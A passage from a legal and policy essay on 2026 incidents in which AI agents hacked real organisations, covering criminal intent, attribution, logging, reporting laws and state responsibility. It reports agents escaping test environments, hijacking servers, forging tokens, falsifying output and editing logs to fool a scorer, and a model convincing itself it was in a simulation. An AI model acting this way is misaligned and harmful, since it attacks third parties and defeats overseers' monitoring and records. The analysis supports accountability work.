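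An AI coding tool designed and ran these experiments and first assessed the results, with minimal human steering, so the results deserve some caution. The main finding is easy to believe after the incidents of 2026. But persistence mostly shows what an agent was aiming at, which nobody disputes in a hacking exercise. It is harder to establish whether the agent knew that the target was real and off limits.

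Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which would give a court a kind of evidence it never has with a human defendant. Anthropic has described what three of its models wrote during their break-ins.

Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was a real company, which in a person would look like knowledge. But in two of its four runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise, much like a penetration tester who wrongly believes that her contract covers a server. Anthropic explains the other two runs in the same way but doesn't report any such reasoning in them, and a court might not accept that explanation.

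Claude Mythos 5's intent is harder to judge. It wrote that publishing its malicious package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution" if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that certified its internet connections, which were genuine. Publishing the package required an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model looked for a free phone service, tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone service, and then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. Yet when real computers began installing the package, the model took them for scripted actors, which is consistent with a sincere belief that it was in a simulation.

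Sincerity matters because the law generally judges intent on the facts as the defendant believed them. Ashton cites a man who smuggled cannabis believing it was currency, and who also believed, wrongly, that importing currency was illegal. He was not guilty, because what he thought he was doing was not a crime. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it is false. If Mythos 5 were a person and its belief were sincere, it would have a defence to any charge that required knowledge, even if its reasons for the belief were poor.

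Such a rule rewards self-deception. Ashton suggests that an algorithm might misjudge the likely results of its actions in a way that keeps it from "intending" a crime. Training could encourage this without anyone noticing, because a model that convinces itself it is in a simulation can finish the task and receive the reward.

The third model, which Anthropic hadn't released, broke into a real company's machine but stopped once it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. That is good evidence that it wasn't willing to attack a real company knowingly.

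The written reasoning may not reflect what drove the model, although all of this assumes that it does. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Those models are now old, and the questions were short. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is more encouraging. It found that a model has much more trouble hiding what it is doing when a task is so hard that the model has to work through it in writing. A break-in with many steps is that sort of task. The record is therefore probably a better guide to how an agent broke in than to why it thought it was allowed to.

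A model may also tailor what it writes to its expected readers. Some of the Hugging Face agents wanted to falsify their records to fool the scorer. If an agent expects that a reader might penalise it, an admission like "NOT okay" deserves more weight than an excuse.

A court could check the written reasoning by experiment. Ward and colleagues adapt their definition into a test in which researchers guarantee the outcome, run the system again, and see whether it behaves differently. They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of one trained agent, it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, which showed that it had never intended to get the coin. Investigators could similarly give Opus 4.7 the hidden information at the start, or tell it plainly that the company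 was real and outside the exercise, and see whether it still attacked the company.

The method can give the wrong result, because changing the facts may also alert the model to possible harm. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the word "C-4" made the model recognize what it was translating or put more weight on avoiding harm.

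Outsiders currently depend on developers for this evidence. When Anthropic announced the incidents, it planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts.

### Putting the agent on trial

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy thinks that if an AI agent can have something like intent, the law could punish it. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) quotes his view that criminal liability can apply to "any entity — human, corporate or AI entity" that meets all the requirements of an offence. He argues that the law convicts corporations even though they have no minds of their own.

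Abbott and Sarch take seriously the idea that an AI can have intent, especially for what they call "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does something criminal and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. They sketch how a court might find the mental part of a crime in an AI. An AI has a purpose if it monitors its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour to make a result more likely. It knows a fact if it reliably acts as though the fact were practically certain, says so when asked, and changes its plans when it learns otherwise. By these standards, the Hugging Face agents had the purpose of getting in and knew they were acting outside their task.

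Another objection is that a machine that feels no pain cannot be punished. Abbott and Sarch reply that punishment only has to be *normally* unpleasant. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison, but sending him there was still punishment. They also suggest that shutting an AI down might set back its interests in a minimal sense, as drought sets back a plant's, though few victims would find that satisfying.

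Abbott and Sarch conclude that AI should not be punished, because punishment would require radical changes to criminal law, could harm innocent people who own or rely on the system, and might lead to demands for AI rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

The Hugging Face attack supports them. Hundreds of temporary copies of two models carried it out. OpenAI has already retired one of the models, and withdrawing the other, which was on public sale, would have punished customers who had nothing to do with the attack. It is also unclear whether a fresh copy, with no record of the attack, is the same offender.

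Legal personality needn't involve punishment. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that they have more to gain from dealing peacefully with humans than from conflict. An agent with property would also have something to lose in a lawsuit. Gervais and Nay reject personality, partly because it could shift blame away from the humans who keep meaningful control. They note, however, that several American states already let an AI system operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Such a company can own assets and be sued, but its creator could leave it with almost no money, so a victim who won a judgment would collect very little.

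### When the agent owns nothing

If a court accepted that an agent intended to get into a stranger's server, the agent would still have no money to pay the victim, and no prosecutor could charge it. The finding may also be of little use against the people behind the agent. Someone who encourages or helps a criminal can be guilty as an accessory, but Ashton points out that this normally requires a crime by somebody else, and an AI agent can't legally commit one. A person who deliberately uses an agent to break in is guilty whether or not the agent had intent, as he would be with any other tool. A deployer who was only careless did not hack deliberately and is not an accessory to hacking.

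The agent's intent is more useful as evidence of what people knew or suspected. Ashton argues that a clear definition of algorithmic intent would make it harder for owners to say that they didn't know what their algorithm was doing. Gervais and Nay add that developers and deployers who know how persistently agents pursue their goals can't easily call the harm a freak accident. They also say that refusing to test a system may suggest that developers and deployers suspected what the tests would show. The law of corporate guilt determines whether the agent's state of mind can also count as its company's.

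A working definition of intent could also help developers prevent break-ins. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as a new type of actor, increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them, and argues for designing them to obey the law. Many laws forbid an act only when it is done with a particular state of mind, so a developer who wants an agent to follow them has to decide what would count as that state of mind in a machine.

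None of this compensates the victim, who still needs a developer, a deployer or an insurer to pay. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance, shared compensation funds, or making the whole enterprise liable, because proving that a particular person was careless may be unrealistic.

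## How investigators identify the source of an intrusion

Victims can't sue and prosecutors can't charge anyone until somebody works out where the intrusion came from. Hugging Face worked out part of this by itself. The Australian agency that runs Medicare and at least two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into apparently didn't know there was anything to investigate until the developers told them.

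### From traces to a name

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels: tactical (how the intrusion worked), operational (what sort of operation it belonged to) and strategic (who was responsible and why). Analysts move back and forth between them, because they can use a theory about who did it to find new places to look for traces.

When an intruder uses a rented cloud machine to copy a drug company's trial results, an analyst starts with the technical traces: the machine's internet address, the account used, the times and the commands. She searches the company's other logs for the same address and asks the cloud provider who paid for the machine. Sometimes the provider has a real name, but often the card was stolen or the machine belongs to another victim.

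Next, investigators compare the methods and tools with those used in earlier intrusions. If the same custom-made program or the same server appeared in an earlier intrusion, the same people were probably behind both. Security companies group related intrusions this way, and may track the people behind them for years before identifying them.

The investigator then asks who would want unpublished trial results. This is the formal step for considering motive, but her assumptions about motive have usually influenced her work already. She is more likely to think two intrusions are related if the victims have something in common, and her guess about what the intruder was after affects which logs she reads first.

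*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (2013), by Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz, is widely used to organise this work. It represents each step of an intrusion as a diamond with four corners: an adversary, a capability (tools and methods), infrastructure (machines, addresses and accounts) and a victim. An analyst who knows one corner uses it to find another. For example, a malicious program may contain the address of a server, and the server's records may reveal more victims. Motive belongs on the line joining the adversary directly to the victim.

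The model's first axiom also holds that every intrusion has an adversary taking a step towards an intended goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a goal, so they satisfy the axiom in a sense. But the model also distinguishes the operator, who does the hacking, from the customer, who stands to gain from it. The agents were the operators, and there was no customer, since the attack spoiled OpenAI's test and caused the company a lot of trouble without benefiting it. An analyst who reasoned from motive would get only as far as a group of agents trying to pass a test, but tracing the infrastructure would still lead to OpenAI.

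### Which clues an AI agent weakens

People reuse tools because writing new ones takes time, but an AI agent can write a new one for each job. According to OpenAI, agents in the Hugging Face attack used a public screenshot service to load a page that fetched and displayed the data they wanted, then read the data from the screenshot. An analyst is unlikely to find that technique in anyone's earlier work.

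Agents may well have habits that come from the underlying model, but every customer's agents would share them. GPT-5.6 Sol was on public sale, so recognising its style would have left Hugging Face with a very long list of suspects. Hugging Face could not even tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did notice that the surrounding software looked like a tool for security research, but a criminal could equally have downloaded such a tool. Other remnants were misleading. *SEC536*, a course description from the security training organisation SANS, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because scattered code from the test looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

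Working hours can be a good clue to where human intruders live. In 2014 the security company FireEye reported that a group it called APT28 had compiled about 89% of its malicious software between 8 am and 6 pm, Moscow time. Agents don't keep regular working hours, and OpenAI's list of key events shows them at work on Hugging Face at 3 am, 10 am, 4 pm and 11 pm, Universal Time, over a weekend.

The timing of the activity reflected the schedule of a computing cluster. Wijk and colleagues found that activity peaked on Saturday 11 July, after OpenAI had launched more sets of agents on the 10th and 11th. Early on the 12th, a large share of the agents in two batches stopped at the same moment, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Someone with OpenAI's records could have matched this timing to particular test runs in minutes, but Hugging Face had nothing to compare it with.

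The choice of victim can be almost meaningless. Claude Opus 4.7's victim shared a name with a fictional company. Claude Mythos 5 got into a security firm that happened to download the model's package, and Anthropic says the model didn't know the firm existed. An investigator could waste months looking for someone with a grudge against either victim.

What an intruder does with stolen data is often more revealing. Thieves sell it, activists publish it, and spies generally keep it secret. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, according to which the agents accessed only five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. This strongly suggests that the intruder was taking a hacking test, but it doesn't identify who was running the test, because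 others can run ExploitGym without its developers, who had no part in this run.

To find the source, investigators hardly need to know whether the agents were after the answers or clues about the scorer. When an agent is involved, they can still work out what it was trying to get, but they should treat this as evidence of its task and then look for whoever set that task. In the drug company's case, that means asking who might be summarising trials of this class of drugs, as well as the usual question about rivals and stock traders.

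### How Hugging Face learned who it was

The two companies had separate halves of the story for about a week.

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert reveals scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | | Another alert. Staff find that agents have taken over an internal package server, and take it offline |
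| 7 July | | Hacking tests resume |
| 9–13 July | Agents take over outside systems and, from the 11th, break into Hugging Face | Nobody notices that the agents are attacking outsiders |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion and says it has gone to the police; source unknown | |
| 17 July | Receives OpenAI's inquiry | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff begin stopping the tests |
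| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to replace them |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the customer inquiry a day earlier, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On either date, the inquiry was OpenAI asking the victim of its own agents whether OpenAI should be worried.

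Hugging Face's monitoring flagged the intrusion. While fighting it off, its staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. According to Schneier's excerpt, the roughly 17,600 recovered actions ran from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent about the first two of those four and a half days on other people's systems.

Those systems made the trail hard to follow. The agents' base was a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet. The agents stored tools and stolen data in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, using a login they had found in a public archive of leaked text. An investigator who traced the attack only as far as the Modal customer or the holder of that account would have accused another victim.

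Hugging Face's evidence contained both the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the Organization 1 account. The company told OpenAI about both on 20 July. Four days earlier, it had said publicly that it didn't know the source of the intrusion, so it either hadn't yet found the hostname or hadn't understood what it meant.

This is the best reason to think that Hugging Face or the police would eventually have traced the intrusion to OpenAI. I doubt it would have been quick, because a server can appear in an attacker's logs for several reasons. Its owner may be the attacker or another victim, or the attacker may have planted the name to mislead investigators. Because OpenAI is so prominent, most analysts would surely have first suspected that somebody had broken into its systems, and only OpenAI's own records could rule that out.

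The match on 20 July depended on luck as well as good practice. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came from agents attacking OpenAI's own network, which OpenAI describes as a separate chain of events from the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff then searched the files that the agents had stored at Organization 1, found Hugging Face's credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. When Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion, the two companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

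A company's claim that its own model carried out an intrusion needs checking like any other attribution. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody corroborated it, because it advertised how capable the models were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the companies' first accounts differed. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report reconciled the two, saying that agents used exposed credentials to get onto the platform and malicious datasets to get from there into the machines behind it. Small differences remain. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives Hugging Face's time for the first command with full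 control of an outside machine as 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI first confirms such control at 11:34. But the two companies independently found the same credentials, hostname and storage account, which is much stronger evidence than most cyber attributions have.

### Intrusions that nobody noticed

Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but Anthropic says that neither of the two organisations it managed to reach about its own three incidents had detected anything. One of the two may have been the security firm. The incidents went back to April, and Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found all three by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The public registry's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but they screened for malicious code and did not identify who had published it. The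 account that published it could be traced only to an address at a free email provider.

In the Medicare case, the delay was longer and the developer has less of an excuse. The agent got into the statistics portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia). Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days later, after searching through "billions" of old runs. OpenAI emailed the victim, Services Australia, on 10 September, 29 days after that.

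The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September and confirmed the flaw on the 15th. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

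The agent left little for anyone to notice, and nothing in the published record suggests that Services Australia would have found the intrusion on its own. In all these cases, the developer held the decisive evidence and had some choice about when to hand it over, so its incentive to confess matters.

### Putting a name on the agent

One remedy is to make agents identify themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and co-authors, proposes identifiers that show the people and systems an agent deals with that an AI is involved, and possibly which AI it is and who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and different co-authors, discusses tying an agent's identity to a person or company, as a number plate ties a car to its registered keeper.

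The Web Bot Auth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is developing a way for websites to verify who operates an automated agent. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a known address on its own site. The agent's software signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the destination site and the time. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Anyone can put OpenAI's name in the text of a request, but signing it as OpenAI requires OpenAI's private key. OpenAI has signed requests from its consumer product ChatGPT agent in this way since 2025.

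Inside organisations, the more common problem is that several agents share one login. Many of OpenAI's research agents had the same credential for the package server, which makes it harder to tell from the server's logs which agent did what. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents, decide what each may do and keep reliable records of what it did.

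Signed requests would have been most useful in the Medicare case. The agent was doing web research, and its commands went through the portal's public interface. If OpenAI's systems had signed every outgoing request, the agency's logs would have linked the intrusion to OpenAI from the first day, though someone would still have had to check them. The signature would also have to come from software that the agent can't switch off or bypass.

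Request signatures would have helped Hugging Face far less, because the agents got out through a flaw in the package server and then attacked from Modal. A request sent from someone else's machine carries that machine's signature or, more likely, none. A missing signature isn't suspicious either, as long as ordinary browsers don't sign their requests.

Stolen credentials make this worse, because the victim's logs then contain a valid identity that belongs to someone else. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Hugging Face's systems identified anyone who used them as a customer. The agents later obtained the company's signing material and used it to forge a token, which passed even a cryptographic check. An account identifier shows whose account it is, but an investigator needs evidence about the machine and the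 session to find out who is using it.

Identifiers work better for tracing accidents than crimes, because a deployer who means no harm has no reason to hide its name. The usual objection, that criminals will remove them, therefore matters less here. The main weakness is that an agent may, on its own initiative, route its activity through other people's systems and lose the identifier along the way.

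### Keeping the records

Anthropic could find its six bad runs only because it had kept the transcripts. If the victim doesn't notice an intrusion, the source's logs may be the only evidence anyone reads.

A useful log of an agent's work would include its instructions, its written reasoning, the tools it used, the accounts it logged in with and every outside address it contacted, all with accurate times. The outside addresses matter most to a victim because they would let a developer answer a simple question, such as whether a particular machine was the developer's at 4:38 on Saturday morning, without revealing anything secret.

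Investigators also need logs that the agent cannot edit. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 7% of the transcripts they examined, at least 96 of about 1,300, contained false output that an agent had deliberately produced. An agent would appear to run one command while running another. All the examples they saw were small, obvious tests of the technique. Agents also edited some activity logs, but not the ones from which OpenAI produced the transcripts. If OpenAI had stored only the logs that the agents could edit, the investigation would have been much less trustworthy.

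Investigators can struggle to read so much material. Like Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face used AI to go through its logs, and did in hours what would normally take days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. According to The Record, OpenAI afterwards gave the company access to its models without the restrictive filters. Other victims may not get the same help.

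Keeping logs doesn't oblige a developer to search them or show them to anyone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

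### Duties to report

Legislators have begun to require some reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline and, as amended, defines these incidents similarly.

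Australia is planning new AI rules in direct response to the Medicare intrusion. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would have to notify government officials of incidents involving their systems. A new regulator would enforce the rules, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the penalties as significant. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

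| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Australia, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control of it; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Much the same | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Not yet set |
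| Hugging Face | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Anthropic's incidents | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, by type |
| Medicare | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

California's SB 53 addresses AI systems that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but it counts such an attack as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the 2026 intrusions came close to either threshold.

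The clause on deception is the only one that might cover the Hugging Face attack, and a regulator could reasonably decide that it does or that it doesn't. The agents broke through OpenAI's network controls and tried to falsify their own records. But they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that forcing a way through a network control isn't deception. The clause also excludes tests designed to bring out the behaviour in question. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, though not hacking of the company running the test.

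The deadlines would have made a difference only in the Medicare case, which the two American laws probably don't cover. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection. Anthropic took three days to notify its victims. If the deadlines had run from when OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident, on 12 August at the latest, New York's would have expired on 15 August and California's on 27 August, both well before the email of 10 September.

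Even a report made on time might not have reached the victim. Reports under California's SB 53 go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests, and the law doesn't require a developer to tell the owner of a system that its model broke into. Data breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to notify people, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the breach. Services Australia would be more likely to find out under its own government's proposals, provided that the report goes to an office with staff on duty.

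The American laws also apply only to developers. They would not cover the UK's AI Security Institute, which was running other companies' models, or a university group whose agent accidentally gets into a drug company's server. Such a group may have no logs of the intrusion and no security team to investigate it.

All these deadlines start when an incident is discovered, so they don't apply to the 55 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident or the three months before Anthropic looked at its April runs. Both companies found their incidents by reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. A rule requiring developers to check agents' outside connections regularly, and to tell the owner of any system an agent had entered without permission, would have covered both incidents.

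## When the source or the victim is a state

The Medicare intrusion and the AI Security Institute (AISI) case both involved governments. An Australian government agency runs Medicare, and AISI is part of a British government department. An intrusion involving a government can become a dispute between countries.

Australia treated the Medicare intrusion as a dispute with a company. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). A government taskforce set out to examine whether the agent's intrusion broke Australian law (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). Australia does not appear to have blamed the United States, and it would have struggled to do so under the ordinary rules of international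 law.

### Whose act it is

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits a wrong when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted the Articles as a statement of existing law.

Under article 4, anything a state organ does counts as the state's own act, and an organ can be any ministry, court, army unit or local authority. Article 7 applies this even to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, if they are acting in an official capacity. The official commentary from the International Law Commission (2007) gives the example of a Frenchman named Caire, who was murdered by two Mexican officers. They tried to extort money from him, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under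 cover of their rank and used means that their rank gave them. In 1898, Spain had argued that without such a rule there would usually be no way to prove whether an official had been following orders.

Private conduct is not normally attributed to a state. Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice read this exception narrowly in a case about the contras, rebels whom the United States paid and supported against Nicaragua's government. The court held that American money and general influence were not enough to attribute all the contras' acts to the United States. For the contras' abuses to be attributed to it, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations in which they took place. An international criminal tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall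 control", though it was deciding a different legal question.

According to the commentary, a state that gives private parties lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If the state effectively controls those parties, however, it is responsible even when they ignore its instructions.

### When a state's intent matters

The Articles set no general requirement of intent. According to the commentary, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention", unless the particular obligation has a mental element. The obligation not to commit genocide, for example, has one because the definition of genocide includes an intent to destroy a group.

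Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, argues that a state violates another country's sovereignty if its autonomous software damages a network there while mapping it, even if nobody could have foreseen the damage. He reasons that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more reasonable it is for that state, and not the victim, to bear the consequences of a mistake.

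Unlawful intervention means coercing another state over something it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or trade policy, and Schmitt thinks this implies intent. A state that shuts down a country's only international port with ransomware is intervening if it aims to force the country to change its trade policy, but not if it aims to make money.

The sovereignty rule is less settled than Schmitt's example suggests. In 2018 Britain's attorney general denied that any such rule exists for cyber operations. France holds that a foreign state organ violates its sovereignty by producing any effect on French territory by digital means. Most lawyers seem to accept that permanently disabling a system violates sovereignty, but they disagree about anything milder. Spying alone is generally not a violation.

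International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that the law increasingly relies on effects, causation and foreseeability, including when applying the ban on the use of force. But the International Court of Justice has considered purpose in use-of-force cases.

In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States responded by attacking Iranian oil platforms and claimed self-defence, which is available only against an "armed attack". In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) rejected the claim. The United States had to prove that Iran fired the missile, and its evidence (unclear satellite images and a witness who saw a missile pass overhead) was too weak. Iran did not have to prove that Iraq had fired it.

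The Court then found that even if Iran was behind all the incidents, there had been no armed attack. A missile fired from over 100 km away could not have been aimed at the particular ship it hit, and nobody had shown that a mine that struck another tanker was laid "with the specific intention of harming that ship, or other United States vessels".

Lawyers disagree about how broadly this phrase applies. A mine in a shipping lane can hit any ship, so the Court may only have been asking whether the United States was the target, rather than requiring a hostile purpose for every armed attack. None of the 2026 intrusions came close to an armed attack. But if an agent looking for test answers wrecked a foreign power station, under the broader reading the victim state could not lawfully respond with force, even if another state had been running the agent.

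### The duty to stop harm from one's territory

A state is also at fault if it knowingly allows its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had given no warning.

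The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by international experts, edited by Schmitt, applies this duty to cyber operations with serious consequences for another state. A state that knows about such an operation must take feasible steps to end it. Most of the experts did not think a state also had to monitor its networks to prevent one.

France, Germany and the Netherlands accept a binding duty of this sort. The United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not persuaded that customary law contains one for cyberspace. In 2015, states agreed at the United Nations that they *should not* knowingly allow such use of their territory, but only as a voluntary norm. The disagreement over a binding duty matters for AI agents because the two largest developers in these incidents are American companies, and their conduct will rarely be attributable to the United States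 under article 8.

### Medicare and the British institute

No court has applied these rules to either case, and no government appears to have taken a public position on how they apply, so what follows is analysis.

OpenAI is a private company, and there is no sign that the US government instructed or controlled its research on medical spending. The intrusion was therefore not an act of the United States. Under article 11, the United States could become responsible by acknowledging the conduct and adopting it as its own, but it has no reason to. *Corfu Channel* does not help Australia much either. The US government could hardly have known about the intrusion in June, when OpenAI did not, and by the time OpenAI found it there was nothing left to stop. The argument would be stronger for a future intrusion if the same developer had repeated intrusions and the US government knew and did nothing,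 but a court would still have to accept the duty and find the harm serious.

AISI is much easier to connect to a state. Article 4 covers organs with "any other functions", so it doesn't matter that the institute was doing research and not spying. Britain might argue that the agents acted on their own initiative. But if an agent is a tool, as the Australian Army Research Centre suggests, the institute acted through it. If an agent is more like an official who has exceeded his instructions, article 7 still attributes its conduct to Britain. Comparing it to an outside contractor wouldn't help Britain either, because AISI ran the agents on its own systems and could shut them down.

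Britain also could not easily plead *force majeure*, the excuse for an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes it impossible for a state to meet its obligations. Under Article 23, a state cannot use the excuse if it helped to cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. AISI had deliberately turned off the hacking filters and opened the internet connection.

| | OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | AISI's agents |
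|---|---|---|
| Act of a state | No | Very probably, of the United Kingdom |
| Violation of sovereignty | Not without a responsible state. The effects (files read, one small test file created) would be enough on France's view but probably not on most others | Doubtful, because AISI found no real-world harm. Britain denies that the rule exists |
| Unlawful intervention | No, nobody was trying to coerce Australia | No, for the same reason |
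| Failure to stop harm | Weak, because the US government apparently didn't know | Hardly needed, because a state body ran the agents |

So the intrusion into a government system probably had no state behind it, and the case that did have one probably broke no rule. Writers disagree about whether AI has created a gap in the law. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that there is a structural "accountability vacuum" for cyber operations that AI initiates, partly because the laws of war assume human operators. An expert workshop described in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) concluded that AI makes no qualitative difference that would stop the existing rules from applying. The workshop's view is more convincing for operations that a state runs, because attribution depends on the state's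 relationship to whoever launched the software, not on anyone's control of each step. The Medicare case shows an older gap, since states usually aren't legally responsible for what their companies do.

### How an accident could look like an attack

These conclusions depend on knowing who ran the agent. A government under attack may have to decide how to respond before it knows.

From outside, AISI's worst run would have looked like an unknown person using false identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. In a similar case in 2024, someone calling himself Jia Tan got a back door into XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after apparently fake accounts had pressed its maintainer to share control. Many researchers suspected a state was behind it. AISI's traffic also left through Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. Lowenstein Sandler reports that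 the use of Tor alerted AISI's own security staff.

Deliberate attacks increasingly look like unintended ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used its Claude Code product to break into companies and government agencies, with little human supervision. The FBI alert *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (5 December 2026) describes hostile campaigns since October against targets that include governments. It lists some typical signs of an attack by AI agents: fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials. This list also fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

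*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites the *Tallinn Manual*'s warning that tracing traffic to a government computer is "usually insufficient evidence" for blaming that government, since someone else may have taken over the machine. The paper proposes separate findings on which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. These would be useful for an agent like AISI's, which ran on an American company's model under British direction. But even together, they would not show whether anyone meant to hit the victim.

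A state that wrongly blames another state for harm can itself break international law when it responds. International law lets a state take countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, to make another state stop a wrongful act or pay reparations for it, but not simply to punish it. If Australia had noticed the intrusion in June, suspected a foreign government and disabled that government's servers, there would have been no wrongful act to justify the response. The International Law Commission warns that a state taking countermeasures does so at its own risk. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts would not have excused even an honest and reasonable mistake, though some would have.

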